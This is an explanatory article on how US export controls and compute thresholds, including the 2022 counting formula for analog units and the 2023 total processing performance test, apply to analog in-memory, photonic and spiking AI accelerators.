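# How AI Export Controls and Compute Thresholds Measure Analog, Photonic and Spiking Hardware

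## How chip export controls work and what non-digital accelerators are

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips, above all to China, and decides which chips need a licence largely by a performance number. This number is calculated from how many multiplications and additions a chip can perform each second and how many bits its numbers have. For an ordinary digital chip, both quantities can be determined from the design. A much smaller group of chips multiplies and adds using electric currents inside a memory array, light, or brief pulses between artificial neurons, and for these it is often unclear what to count. The same uncertainty affects AI laws that place duties on a developer once training a model has taken more than a set number of operations.

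### Licences, lists and kinds of control

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licences for dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Many exports need no licence. To find out whether one does, an exporter works through questions BIS publishes about what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

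The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) catalogues controlled items in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, and the bureau's *Classify your item* explains its structure. In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for a broad category (electronics), the A for a product group (equipment and components) and the last three digits for the entry. After finding the code, the exporter looks up the destination in a country chart, where an X means that a licence is necessary, and then checks for an exception. Items that fit no entry go into a residual class called EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. They usually need no licence unless the buyer, the use or the destination raises a concern.

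Entries on the list describe items by name or by measured properties, and the entry for firearm sights in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the regulation, does both. It covers telescopic sights by name, whatever their quality. It also covers laser aiming devices for firearms, but only those with a wavelength above 400 and no higher than 710 nanometres. This is a parametric control, which applies when an item's measured properties fall within stated limits, whoever buys it. A laser at 750 nanometres is outside the range, even if it is useful for aiming.

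Parametric controls are attractive for chips because an exporter can check a number without knowing anything about the customer. But companies can also design chips to stay under the limit. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors in October 2022, the company cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Controlling a technology by name prevents this, but it requires a workable definition of that technology and covers weak examples as well as powerful ones.

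Other controls depend on the transaction. An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item, and an end-user control because of who will receive it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017) describes product controls as "shaped and limited by parameters" on the control list and country chart, whereas the prohibitions on activities apply, unless otherwise specified, to every item under the regulations, including unlisted ones. An end-use control can therefore apply to a chip of any design, whether or not it has a performance number.

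End-user and end-use controls are weak because they depend on information that regulators may not have. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a BIS register of foreign organisations whose purchases need a licence. The Congressional Research Service points out that the list binds only the entities named on it. After Huawei sold its Honor business in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with US suppliers. End uses are even harder to observe. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that China's merging of military and civilian industry makes it difficult to tell which items serve restricted ends. BIS made that argument to support controls on the activities of US persons, but the same difficulty helps explain why a regulator would want a control that depends only on the chip.

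The main steps since then, in outline:

- October 2022: BIS creates 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers containing them, to keep advanced computing out of China's military modernisation and surveillance.
- October 2023: BIS revises the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below them.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, to curb Chinese access to chips through third countries.
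- January 2026: BIS moves exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, citing the benefits of US leadership in AI.
- November 2026: BIS adds a control on data centres, to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from using controlled chips remotely.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the third of these, the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed most of it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule's stated aim is to bring protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

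Both of the 2026 rules also use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's rate of operations by their bit length, although neither rule sets the limits in 3A090. The January rule in the Federal Register (2026) offers case-by-case review only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it requires an independent US laboratory to confirm the exporter's technical claims. The November rule is an end-use control, but it applies only when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate to the companies concerned. A chip with no clear TPP is therefore hard to assess under these rules as well as under 3A090.

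### Why the rules count multiplications and additions

A neural network stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers, called weights. To process an input, a chip repeatedly multiplies the input's numbers by the weights and adds up the products. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of AI work reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors (tables and lists of numbers). Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work better than general-purpose processors because they have many small arithmetic units working side by side.

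A toy case has all the parts. Let the weights be a table with two rows, (2, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 1), and let the input be the list (5, 2, 1). The product has two entries:

(2 × 5) + (1 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 15

(0 × 5) + (4 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 9

A digital chip does this by repeating one step, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which is a multiplication followed by an addition (D = A × B + C). For the first row it computes 2 × 5 + 0 = 10, then 1 × 2 + 10 = 12, then 3 × 1 + 12 = 15. Each row takes three MACs, so the whole product takes six. By convention a MAC counts as two operations, so the product takes twelve operations.

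Chip makers quote speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. A chip that finished the toy product a billion times a second would perform 12 billion operations per second, or 0.012 TOPS. Real hardware does many MACs at once. Nvidia's first Tensor Cores, which Del Sozzo and colleagues date to 2017, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third in every clock cycle. The result has sixteen entries and each takes four MACs, so one core performed 64 MACs, or 128 operations, per cycle. If the clock ran at one billion cycles per second, each core would reach 0.128 TOPS. The chip's peak rating is the per-core figure multiplied by the number of cores, so it can be calculated without running a program.

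The rating is a theoretical maximum, and it includes operations that don't affect the result, such as the step 0 × 5 in the toy product. Some Nvidia chips can finish sooner by skipping zeros that fall in a regular pattern. The US metric leaves out this speedup and rates these chips as if they processed every number.

Bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number in an operation. With n digits a chip can distinguish 2ⁿ values, so eight bits give 256 values and sixteen give 65,536. The input 5 is 101 in binary and fits in three bits, and the answer 15 needs four. Sixteen-bit arithmetic is generally faster than 32-bit arithmetic, takes less chip area and uses half the memory. Counting only operations would overstate the performance of a chip that works on very short numbers. Outside export control, Del Sozzo and colleagues report that "Huang's law", a popular estimate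 of GPU progress, mixes results from sixteen bits down to four and gives nearly double the rate of progress that they measure. TPP roughly corrects for differences in bit length by multiplying operations by bit length.

### Three other routes to the same answer

An analog in-memory computing chip stores each weight in a grid of memory cells as a cell's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. To run the toy product, the chip puts voltages in the proportion 5, 2 and 1 on three input wires. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is voltage times conductance, so the cells that hold 2, 1 and 3 pass currents of 10, 2 and 3 units. These currents merge on a shared output wire, which carries 15, while a second output wire carries 9. Some designs use charge on capacitors instead of current. The weights never leave the memory, which saves the energy a digital chip uses to fetch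 them. However, the output is only approximately 15, because cells vary and circuits are noisy.

A photonic matrix multiplier can represent inputs as the brightness of light beams and weights as optical elements that each let through a fixed fraction of the light. An element cannot let through more light than it receives, so the designer scales the weights down. Dividing the first row by four gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. Beams of brightness 5, 2 and 1 then come out at 2.5, 0.5 and 0.75. A detector adds them to get 3.75, and multiplying by four restores the 15. Many designs instead split and recombine the beams in a mesh of interferometers, where light waves reinforce or cancel one another, which also allows negative numbers. Light crosses a chip in a fraction of a nanosecond, but in practice the speed of the calculation depends on how fast the surrounding electronics can change the inputs and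 read the detectors.

In a spiking processor, each artificial neuron keeps a running total, called its potential. When a spike arrives, the neuron adds the weight of that connection, and when the total passes a threshold, it sends out a spike. Suppose the inputs 5, 2 and 1 each arrive as that number of spikes, which is one of several possible codes. Ignoring the threshold, the first neuron adds 2 five times, 1 twice and 3 once, and reaches 15 after eight additions. The second neuron has no connection to the first input, because that weight is zero, and reaches 9 after three additions. The total is eleven additions and no multiplications. If the first input sent no spikes, there would be five fewer additions, but the digital count would stay at six MACs. Many spiking chips are made of ordinary digital logic, so the difficulty with them lies more in how often they compute than in how they compute.

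Almost all of these machines are partly digital. An analog or photonic core typically sits between two sets of converters. One set turns binary inputs into voltages or light, and the other turns the results back into binary numbers. Digital circuits around the core usually store data, schedule the work and carry out steps that the core cannot. The toy product needs five conversions, three in and two out, for only six multiplications. A grid of 256 by 256 cells performs 65,536 multiplications for 512 conversions, and that ratio is much of the reason for building such chips. The converters also strongly affect the speed and precision of the whole device.

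Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, a company announcement from November 2026, describes a larger-scale hybrid in which Q.ANT, a German firm, coupled its photonic processor to an AMD GPU and ran a language model on the pair. The photonic processor replaced a compute-intensive layer of the model with Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. It plugs into a standard server, and the company presents it as a co-processor for conventional chips.

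### A number for one kind of machine

A digital chip's peak performance is calculated from the number of multipliers, the clock rate and the bit width of the circuits. An analog grid has no separate multiplier circuits to count and no binary digits before the output converter. It is therefore unclear what a licensing officer can learn about such a grid from a measure designed for digital arithmetic.

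One way to score the machine is to count the digital operations it replaces. The grid produced 15 and 9, so it would count as six MACs. This method is simple, but it treats an approximate 15 the same as an exact one, and it counts work that a spiking chip is designed to avoid. Another way is to count only the digital circuits, but then the core that does most of the multiplying may add nothing to the score. The 2022 US rules were closer to the first method and expressly counted analog, photonic and spiking operations. The wording that replaced them in 2023 is closer to the second and refers to "digital processing units".

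How urgent this is depends on whether anyone sells such machines for serious AI work. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it is best for photonics. Lightelligence, a Shanghai company, listed in Hong Kong in April, and its shares rose roughly 380% on the first day of trading, according to Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*. The company claims to be the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale. In June it opened a laboratory with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, thinks fundamental scientific challenges still keep photonic chips from reaching their theoretical performance, according to Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*.

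Some of the money in photonics is also going into moving data with light rather than computing with it. Lightmatter still calls itself a leader in photonic computing, but *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (Photonics Online, 2026) reports that the company showed optical links for AI servers at a data-centre hardware summit in 2026. In the second half of 2027, Q.ANT plans to offer commercial systems that combine its two latest processors. This evidence suggests that photonic hardware cannot yet replace the GPUs that the rules were written to control, but that regulators can no longer treat it as only a laboratory technology.

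## The 2022 US rule that counted analog, photonic and spiking operations

From 21 October 2022 to 17 November 2023, the US control list included a performance test for analog, photonic and spiking chips. BIS wrote the test into 3A090 when it created that entry. The test had a very broad definition of the hardware, a formula for counting operations and a fixed number in place of bit length. The formula causes the most trouble, as a simple analog array shows.

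### The text of 3A090.a

A chip had to meet two conditions to fall under 3A090.a. The first was a combined transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more across all inputs and outputs. Traffic with volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, did not count. A chip that could be programmed to reach 600 also met the condition. Nvidia's A800 stayed under this limit, and BIS left the limit out of the entry's main test in 2023.

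The second condition was a score of 4800 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four ways to reach it:

- a.1 covered digital processors that execute machine instructions, such as the cores of a GPU. Their score was TOPS times bit length.
- a.2 covered digital "primitive computational units" that did not already count under a.1, with the same score.
- a.3 covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" primitive computational units. Their score was TOPS times 8.
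- a.4 covered any combination of these, with the scores added together.

An analog chip therefore needed 600 TOPS, exactly as much as a digital chip working on 8-bit numbers. A 16-bit digital chip needed 300.

Paragraph a.4 mattered because almost every analog or photonic chip is partly digital. Suppose a chip had analog arrays rated at 400 TOPS and a digital processor rated at 100 TOPS with 16-bit numbers. The arrays would score 3,200 and the processor 1,600. Neither would reach the limit alone, but together they would score 4,800, exactly the limit, and the chip would need a licence for export to China if its links were fast enough. BIS reviewed most of these licence applications under a presumption of denial.

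Chips that missed 3A090 could still fall under 3A991.p, a lower tier that BIS added in the same rule. It covered chips with at least 8 TOPS at any bit length, or a transfer rate of at least 150 gigabytes per second. These chips faced the same anti-terrorism controls as those under 3A090, which covered Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not the added licence requirement for China. Both entries list in-memory and neural processors among their examples, so BIS almost certainly had unconventional hardware in mind.

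### What a primitive computational unit was

Under BIS's definition, a primitive computational unit had at least one input and at least one output. It could also have weights that users can modify, but it did not need any. Each weight, input and output may be an analog signal level or a digital number. Read literally, this definition covers almost any circuit, even a single logic gate.

The list of examples makes the intended scope clearer. It includes artificial neurons, MAC units, floating-point units, analog multipliers and spiking units. It also includes processing units that use photonics, nonlinear optics, memristors, spintronics (which uses electron spin, a magnetic property) or magnonics (which uses magnetic waves), and units whose memory is analog or "multi-level", meaning that it holds more than two levels. A memristor is a component that keeps its resistance until an electrical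 signal changes it. If a circuit can distinguish sixteen resistance values, one memristor can store four bits.

The same type of component could fall under different paragraphs of the rule. The 2025 review *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* covers memristors in multi-level storage, digital logic and analog networks of artificial neurons. A memristor in a digital logic circuit would belong under a.2, with its real bit length, while one holding an analog weight would belong under a.3, with the factor of 8. Spiking chips divide the same way, and those built from ordinary digital logic would have gone under a.2.

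An advantage of the definition was that it did not depend on the physics of the device, so BIS would not have needed to amend it for each new physical method of multiplication.

### Counting with 2N-1

Under the technical notes, a unit performed 2N-1 operations each time it updated an output based on N inputs. Each modifiable weight in the unit counted as an input.

The first row of the toy product from the previous section combines three signals with three weights. N is 6, so the row counts as 11 operations. The actual arithmetic is three multiplications and two additions, or 5 operations. The usual convention of two operations per MAC gives 6.

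The gap is about the same for an array of realistic size. An analog array of 256 by 256 cells might produce new results every 100 nanoseconds, or ten million times a second. Each of its 256 outputs depends on 256 signals and 256 weights, so N is 512 and each output counts as 1,023 operations. The array therefore counts as performing 261,888 operations per update, or about 2.62 TOPS at that rate. Counting two operations per MAC would give about half that.

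| How to count | Operations per update | TOPS | Arrays needed for 600 TOPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2N-1, with each column of cells as one unit | 261,888 | 2.62 | 230 |
| 2N-1, with each cell as one unit | 196,608 | 1.97 | 306 |
| Two operations per MAC | 131,072 | 1.31 | 458 |

The middle row is included because the definition did not set the boundaries of a unit. A single cell multiplies one signal by one weight, so it could count as an "analog multiplier unit". N is then 2 and the cell performs 3 operations, while the addition on the shared wire goes uncounted because it belongs to no unit. On an even stranger reading, the whole array is one unit and all 65,536 weights count toward every output. That gives 337 TOPS, and two arrays would cross the limit. That reading is probably wrong, since the formula counts the inputs on which an output is based, and each output depends on only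 256 of the weights.

The arithmetic suggests that the drafters doubled the count by mistake. A sum of n products takes n multiplications and n-1 additions, or 2n-1 operations in all. The formula is therefore right if N counts only the signals, which gives 2 × 256 - 1 = 511. Counting signals and weights together gives 512 numbers to combine two at a time, which takes N-1 operations, or 511 again. BIS seems to have taken the formula from the first method and the definition of N from the second.

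The MAC unit, the simplest item on BIS's list, is another example. It has three inputs, so the formula counts each MAC as five operations instead of the usual two. The difference would have affected digital chips too. A fixed-function accelerator with 8-bit MAC units, rated under a.2, would have reached the limit at 120 trillion MACs per second, while a GPU with identical multipliers, rated under a.1 in the usual way, would have reached it at 300 trillion.

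The rule explicitly raises the count only for modifiable weights. An optical plate with its weights fixed at the factory would have an N of 256 and score half as much as a reprogrammable device doing the same arithmetic. This looks more like a drafting slip than a deliberate choice, although an exporter would have had to comply with the text as it stood. A regulator could reasonably want to score fixed-weight chips lower, because a chip that can run only one network is less useful to a military laboratory. But BIS did not give this reason, and it made no similar distinction among digital processors under a.1.

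Another technical note complicated this, because under it BIS assumed a chip's TOPS to be the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. An analog chip advertised at 400 TOPS, counted in the usual way, would have scored 3,200 by its brochure and about 6,400 by the formula, and BIS did not state which figure took precedence. The notes to 3A991.p included the brochure test but not the formula, so the same chip could have had different ratings under the two entries.

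Both figures were also calculated as if all processing elements worked at once, which is roughly how an analog array runs but not how a spiking chip does.

### The factor of 8

For digital operations, BIS used the bit length of the longest input or output. A current on a wire has no bit length, so a.3 used 8 for every analog device. BIS did not explain the choice, but eight bits is a common precision for running trained networks on digital hardware, which makes it a natural default.

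The factor over-counts imprecise devices. An array that effectively works with 4-bit inputs, weights and outputs would reach 4800 at 600 TOPS, while a digital chip of the same precision would need 1,200 TOPS. The over-count disappears if the array's output converter delivers 8-bit results, because a digital operation with an 8-bit output would also count as 8 bits.

The rule's fixed factor of 8 favored more precise analog devices. USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024) reports that a chip from the start-up TetraMem stores 11 bits per memory device, which Joshua Yang, a researcher and TetraMem co-founder, calls the highest of any known memory technology. With a factor of 11 instead of 8, the limit would have fallen from 600 to about 436 TOPS, so a chip rated at 500 TOPS would have been covered, whereas under a.3 as written it was not.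 The advantage may be smaller in practice, because 11 bits describes how finely a cell can hold a weight, and noise and converters can leave fewer bits in the result.

Designs that build one precise number out of several imprecise devices are harder to count. UMass Amherst describes a circuit that represents a high-precision number as a weighted sum of memristors. If a 16-bit weight is split between two 8-bit cells, counting the work of each cell gives two operations at 8, or 16 in total, which matches a 16-bit digital operation. Counting only the finished product gives 8, half as much. With four 4-bit cells, the first method gives 32, which is too high. The accuracy of the factor therefore depends, like the 2N-1 formula, on the unanswered question of what counts as one unit.

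The fixed factor let BIS apply the rule without measuring precision. An analog chip's effective precision varies with noise, temperature, the age of its cells and the size of the array, and an exporter and a licensing officer could easily disagree about the right test conditions. A fixed factor also stopped a manufacturer from halving its score by describing an 8-bit device as a 4-bit one. Between 4 and 16 bits, the factor is at most twice too high or too low, an error about as large as the one from the counting formula. That seems acceptable in exchange for a number anyone can look up, at least for a first attempt.

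### What commenters asked for

The rule took effect with very little guidance on how to count analog, photonic or spiking operations. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, summarized the chip limit for the public in digital terms only, as 300 TOPS at 16 bits plus the transfer rate. When a questioner asked for a technical contact at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who could clarify new and undefined terms, Kendler said to submit such questions as comments on the rule. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explained what a fabrication "facility" was and which activities of US persons needed a licence, but did not explain how to count an operation.

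The main trade groups' letters did not mention analog units or the calculation of TOPS either. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) objected that BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees on a compressed timetable, and worried that fixed performance limits would eventually cover laptops, phones and cars. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) listed the terms its members found unclear: facility, production, support, facilitation and servicing.

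The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 responsive comments on the October 2022 rule. In its published replies, BIS (2023) grouped those on 3A090 under six topics, none of which concerns a.3, photonics or spiking. Somebody may have raised analog hardware in a letter that BIS summarised more generally, but the summary does not mention it.

The complaints BIS did record were about counting operations in general. One commenter pointed out that TOPS depends on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry does not use consistently. Another asked for a formula. A third raised concerns about programmable chips, which have no inherent calculating capability, and suggested a practical manual. BIS was also asked whether "bit-manipulation operations" could cover any data processing, including a network router's.

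Despite these complaints, the entry did contain a precise formula, the 2N-1 rule, but it was probably mistaken and applied to primitive computational units, the analog part of the entry. For the digital processors in a.1, which included the GPUs most exporters cared about, the notes listed kinds of operation but gave no explicit counting rule and no worked count for a MAC.

### Why BIS replaced the text

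BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered compiling a practitioner's guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, an industry advisory panel, but decided that a simpler calculation would be better. It removed a.1 to a.4, replaced the five technical notes with four and introduced total processing performance (TPP). TPP is calculated from multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), which avoids having to decide how many operations a unit performs. The new test applied to chips with "digital processing units".

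BIS said it wanted to make the calculation clearer and to catch chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. None of its stated reasons was specific to analog, photonic or spiking hardware. It described the new paragraphs as an expansion of the control, which they were for GPUs.

The change of formula makes no difference for a digital chip, since 300 TOPS at 16 bits comes to 4,800 under either formula. For analog arrays, however, BIS had deleted the counting rule, the factor of 8 and the paragraph that named such arrays. Accounts written with GPUs in mind treat the change as minor. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) says BIS "slightly tweaked" its measure of raw computing power, and Del Sozzo and colleagues use TPP even for the October 2022 limit.

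BIS most likely removed a.3 because it was scrapping the whole structure around it. If BIS had deliberately decided to release analog chips, it could easily have announced that, but it did not. BIS did work extensively with its advisory committees on the new parameters, and they may have discussed analog hardware even though the published explanation doesn't mention it.

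## Total processing performance and the words "digital processing units"

Since November 2023, whether a chip falls under 3A090 has depended on its total processing performance (TPP) and on whether it has "one or more digital processing units". Anyone can quickly calculate a GPU's TPP from its data sheet. BIS did not define "digital processing units", and for analog and photonic chips that phrase matters more than TPP.

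### How to calculate TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security uses this definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions. A MAC counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally matches the TOPS figure on a data sheet, or the FLOPS figure if the chip uses floating-point numbers.

Most of the technical notes deal with chips that have several possible ratings:

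- The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip that multiplies 16-bit inputs by 4-bit weights therefore scores as a 16-bit chip. The length of the output no longer matters, as it did in 2022. Many digital chips multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, and these now clearly score as 8-bit chips.
- If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.
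- If a chip can speed up by skipping zeros, the exporter uses the rate without skipping.
- The peak rate is still the highest one the manufacturer claims, although the 2023 text has "annual or brochure", presumably a misprint for "a manual or brochure".
- Each processing unit has its own TPP, and the exporter adds these up.

A TPP of 4,800 puts a chip under 3A090 whatever its size. A chip with a lower TPP can also fall under the entry if it has a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip area that the rule counts.

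| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Below 4,800, the entry applies only to chips that a company designs or markets for data centres. A company can sell a data-centre chip in paragraph b to China under a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, if it tells BIS first. It then waits up to 25 days to learn whether it still needs a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Data-centre chips in paragraph a do not qualify for the exception.

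Nvidia's A100, one of the chips that the 2022 rule targeted, makes a good worked example. It has 432 Tensor Cores, each of which performs 256 MACs per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second:

432 × 256 × 1.41 billion = about 156 trillion MACs per second

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 is only 4% above the limit. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, since 624 TOPS times 8 is also 4,992. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for networks with a regular pattern of zeros. Using that figure would double the TPP, but the note on skipping zeros excludes it. The A800 differs from the A100 only in its slower links, so it has the same TPP and lost its exemption in 2023.

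The A100 has thousands of ordinary arithmetic cores besides its Tensor Cores, and a strict reading of "all processing units" would add their TPP to the total. The usual figure leaves them out. The A100 is over the limit either way, but the total depends on a judgement about which units to count.

The TPP ceiling for case-by-case review of exports to China is 21,000, a little over four times the TPP of the A100, which is now an old chip. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives AMD's MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips below the ceiling.

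### Whether the 2023 wording is still in force

BIS has amended its chip rules many times since 2023 without changing this definition, as far as the published amendments show. The April 2024 corrections removed a reference in 3A090 to a note that did not exist. In February 2025, after several larger rules, BIS reprinted the whole entry in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The limits, the formula and the phrases "digital processing units" and "annual or brochure" were unchanged.

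In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) changed how it reviews applications for China by amending parts of the regulations other than the control list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the new policy takes its definition of TPP from the technical notes to 3A090. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed 3A090 itself, but only by replacing one date in a note about chip designers.

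The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amends the part of the regulations that contains the control list, so it could have changed the definition of TPP. The changes that Morrison Foerster lists in its client alert concern data centres, destinations, chip factories and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. A new definition of TPP would affect every exporter of AI chips, so the firm is unlikely to have left it out. The 2023 wording is therefore very probably still in force.

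### Is an analog core a digital processing unit?

The control list puts double quotation marks around terms defined in the regulations' glossary and single ones around terms that an entry defines for itself. In 3A090, 'total processing performance' has single marks. The phrase *digital processing units* has none, so an exporter has to read it in its ordinary meaning.

An array that multiplies by passing current through a resistance is not digital in the ordinary sense, which is the simplest reason to think that 3A090 leaves out analog cores. The array nearly always sits between converters, so the block as a whole takes in and puts out binary numbers, and one might reasonably call it digital on that basis. But by that standard almost every AI chip on the market is digital, and the word would exclude almost nothing.

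The history of the entry also favours excluding analog units, because BIS replaced a.3, the paragraph for those units, with a test for digital units only. But BIS gave no reason for releasing analog hardware, so it may not have meant to. That possibility doesn't restore the deleted paragraph, but it makes it harder to predict how BIS would answer a company that asked. If the agency never intended to release these chips, it might read "digital" broadly enough to cover them.

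Another textual argument for exclusion comes from the lower-tier entry 3A991.p. BIS revised that entry in the same 2023 rule and gave it the same definition of MacTOPS, but it covers integrated circuits in general and does not mention digital units. If "digital" had no effect in 3A090, there would be little reason to include it there and omit it from 3A991.p. However, the two entries did not match in 2022 either, and people drafting a regulation under time pressure do not always compare its parts this closely.

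On the other side, a note to 3A090 lists neural processors and in-memory processors as examples of the chips the entry covers, and companies often build both with analog circuits. But they also build both with purely digital circuits, so the note makes sense even if the entry covers no analog chips. The note only illustrates the entry, and a chip must still have a digital processing unit to be covered. The same two examples appeared in the 2022 version, which did cover analog hardware, so BIS may have carried them over.

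A better argument for inclusion comes from 4A090, the entry for computers that contain advanced chips. Under its technical note, "computers" include digital, hybrid and analog computers. But 4A090 covers a computer only if it contains a chip that "meets or exceeds the limit in 3A090.a". If no analog chip can meet that limit, then no purely analog computer can fall under 4A090. The mention of analog computers would then have no effect, and lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every word an effect.

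There are two ways around this. Someone could put a GPU into an otherwise analog machine, although most people would then call it a hybrid. Or one could read 4A090 as referring to the limit in 3A090.a, not to the chips that 3A090.a covers. An analog chip with a TPP of 4,800 would then meet the limit even though it has no digital unit. A server full of these chips would need a licence for China, even though the chips shipped on their own would not. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, and the mention of analog computers is more likely left over from when 3A090 had a paragraph for analog chips.

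A chip does not fall under the control just because an exporter can calculate a TPP for it. The definition of MacTOPS is not restricted to digital hardware. An analog array approximately computes D = A × B + C, and its manufacturer usually advertises a TOPS figure, which an exporter could halve to get MacTOPS. The bit length would still be a problem, because a voltage has none.

The case for excluding a core with no digital arithmetic is clearly stronger than the case for including it. The remaining argument for inclusion is that most analog chips also contain digital processors, but that raises a different question.

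### Counting a chip that is partly digital

Paragraph a covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units having either of the following", and then gives the TPP limits. The second "having" could refer to the digital units or to the whole circuit. If it refers to the digital units, they must reach the limit without counting the analog core. If it refers to the whole circuit, a single digital unit is enough to bring the chip within the entry, and the exporter has to calculate the TPP of everything on it.

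A chip might have an analog core that performs 600 TOPS on 8-bit inputs and a small digital processor that performs 20 TOPS on 16-bit numbers. The digital processor alone has a TPP of 320, far below any limit in 3A090. If the analog core also counts, it adds 4,800, for a total of 5,120. The table compares this chip with a purely analog one and a digital in-memory one under three readings of "digital processing units".

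| Chip | Only digital units count | One digital unit makes the whole chip count | Analog cores count as digital units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analog core alone, 600 TOPS with 8-bit inputs | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | 4,800, inside |
| The same core with a 20-TOPS digital processor at 16 bits | 320, outside | 5,120, inside | 5,120, inside |
| Digital in-memory chip, 600 TOPS at 8 bits | 4,800, inside | 4,800, inside | 4,800, inside |

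Purely analog chips, which take in and put out voltages and leave everything else to other parts of the machine, are rare in AI. A converter on such a chip probably would not count as a digital processing unit, since it translates numbers but does not multiply them. A small block of control logic is harder to classify, because it is digital and loosely speaking processes something, but may perform no MACs.

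Hybrid chips are the commercially important case, and the text gives more support than one might expect for counting the whole chip. The technical note defines TPP as a sum over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without "digital" before "processing units". BIS also applied the term "processing units" to non-digital hardware in 2022, when its list of examples included units that use photonics. And the limit can hardly apply to each digital unit separately, because then there would be no reason to add the units up.

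The opposing view is that "processing units" in the note is short for the "digital processing units" in the entry. The deletion of a.4 supports this, since that paragraph expressly told exporters to add analog and digital scores together, and BIS put nothing similar in its place. The broader reading is also somewhat arbitrary, because a tiny digital processor would add 4,800 to a chip's score by making the analog processor beside it count. A company could avoid this by moving the digital processor to a separate chip, because TPP covers only the processing units on a single integrated circuit.

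That kind of avoidance would be difficult, because the analog core would have to send its results off the chip before any digital circuit could work on them. If only digital units count, avoidance is much easier, because a company can do nearly all of its arithmetic in the analog core and keep its score close to zero. The whole-chip sum therefore fits BIS's purpose for the entry better. The text alone perhaps slightly favors that reading too, but a company that counted only its digital units would have a respectable argument.

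Some designs are harder to divide into analog and digital units. Many analog chips feed an 8-bit input into the array one bit at a time. The array multiplies each bit by the weights and adds up the currents, a converter reads the result, and a digital circuit doubles the running total and adds the next reading. The multiplications are analog, and the additions are partly analog and partly digital. The digital circuit cannot perform a full MAC without the array, so counting only digital units could give that circuit a MacTOPS of zero, even though it is an essential part of a block that performs many MACs.

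A digital in-memory chip raises none of these doubts. It puts ordinary logic gates in or beside the memory cells and keeps its numbers binary throughout, so its units are digital and its bit length is known from the design. The note also lists in-memory processors. The chip falls under 3A090 at the same TPP threshold as a GPU.

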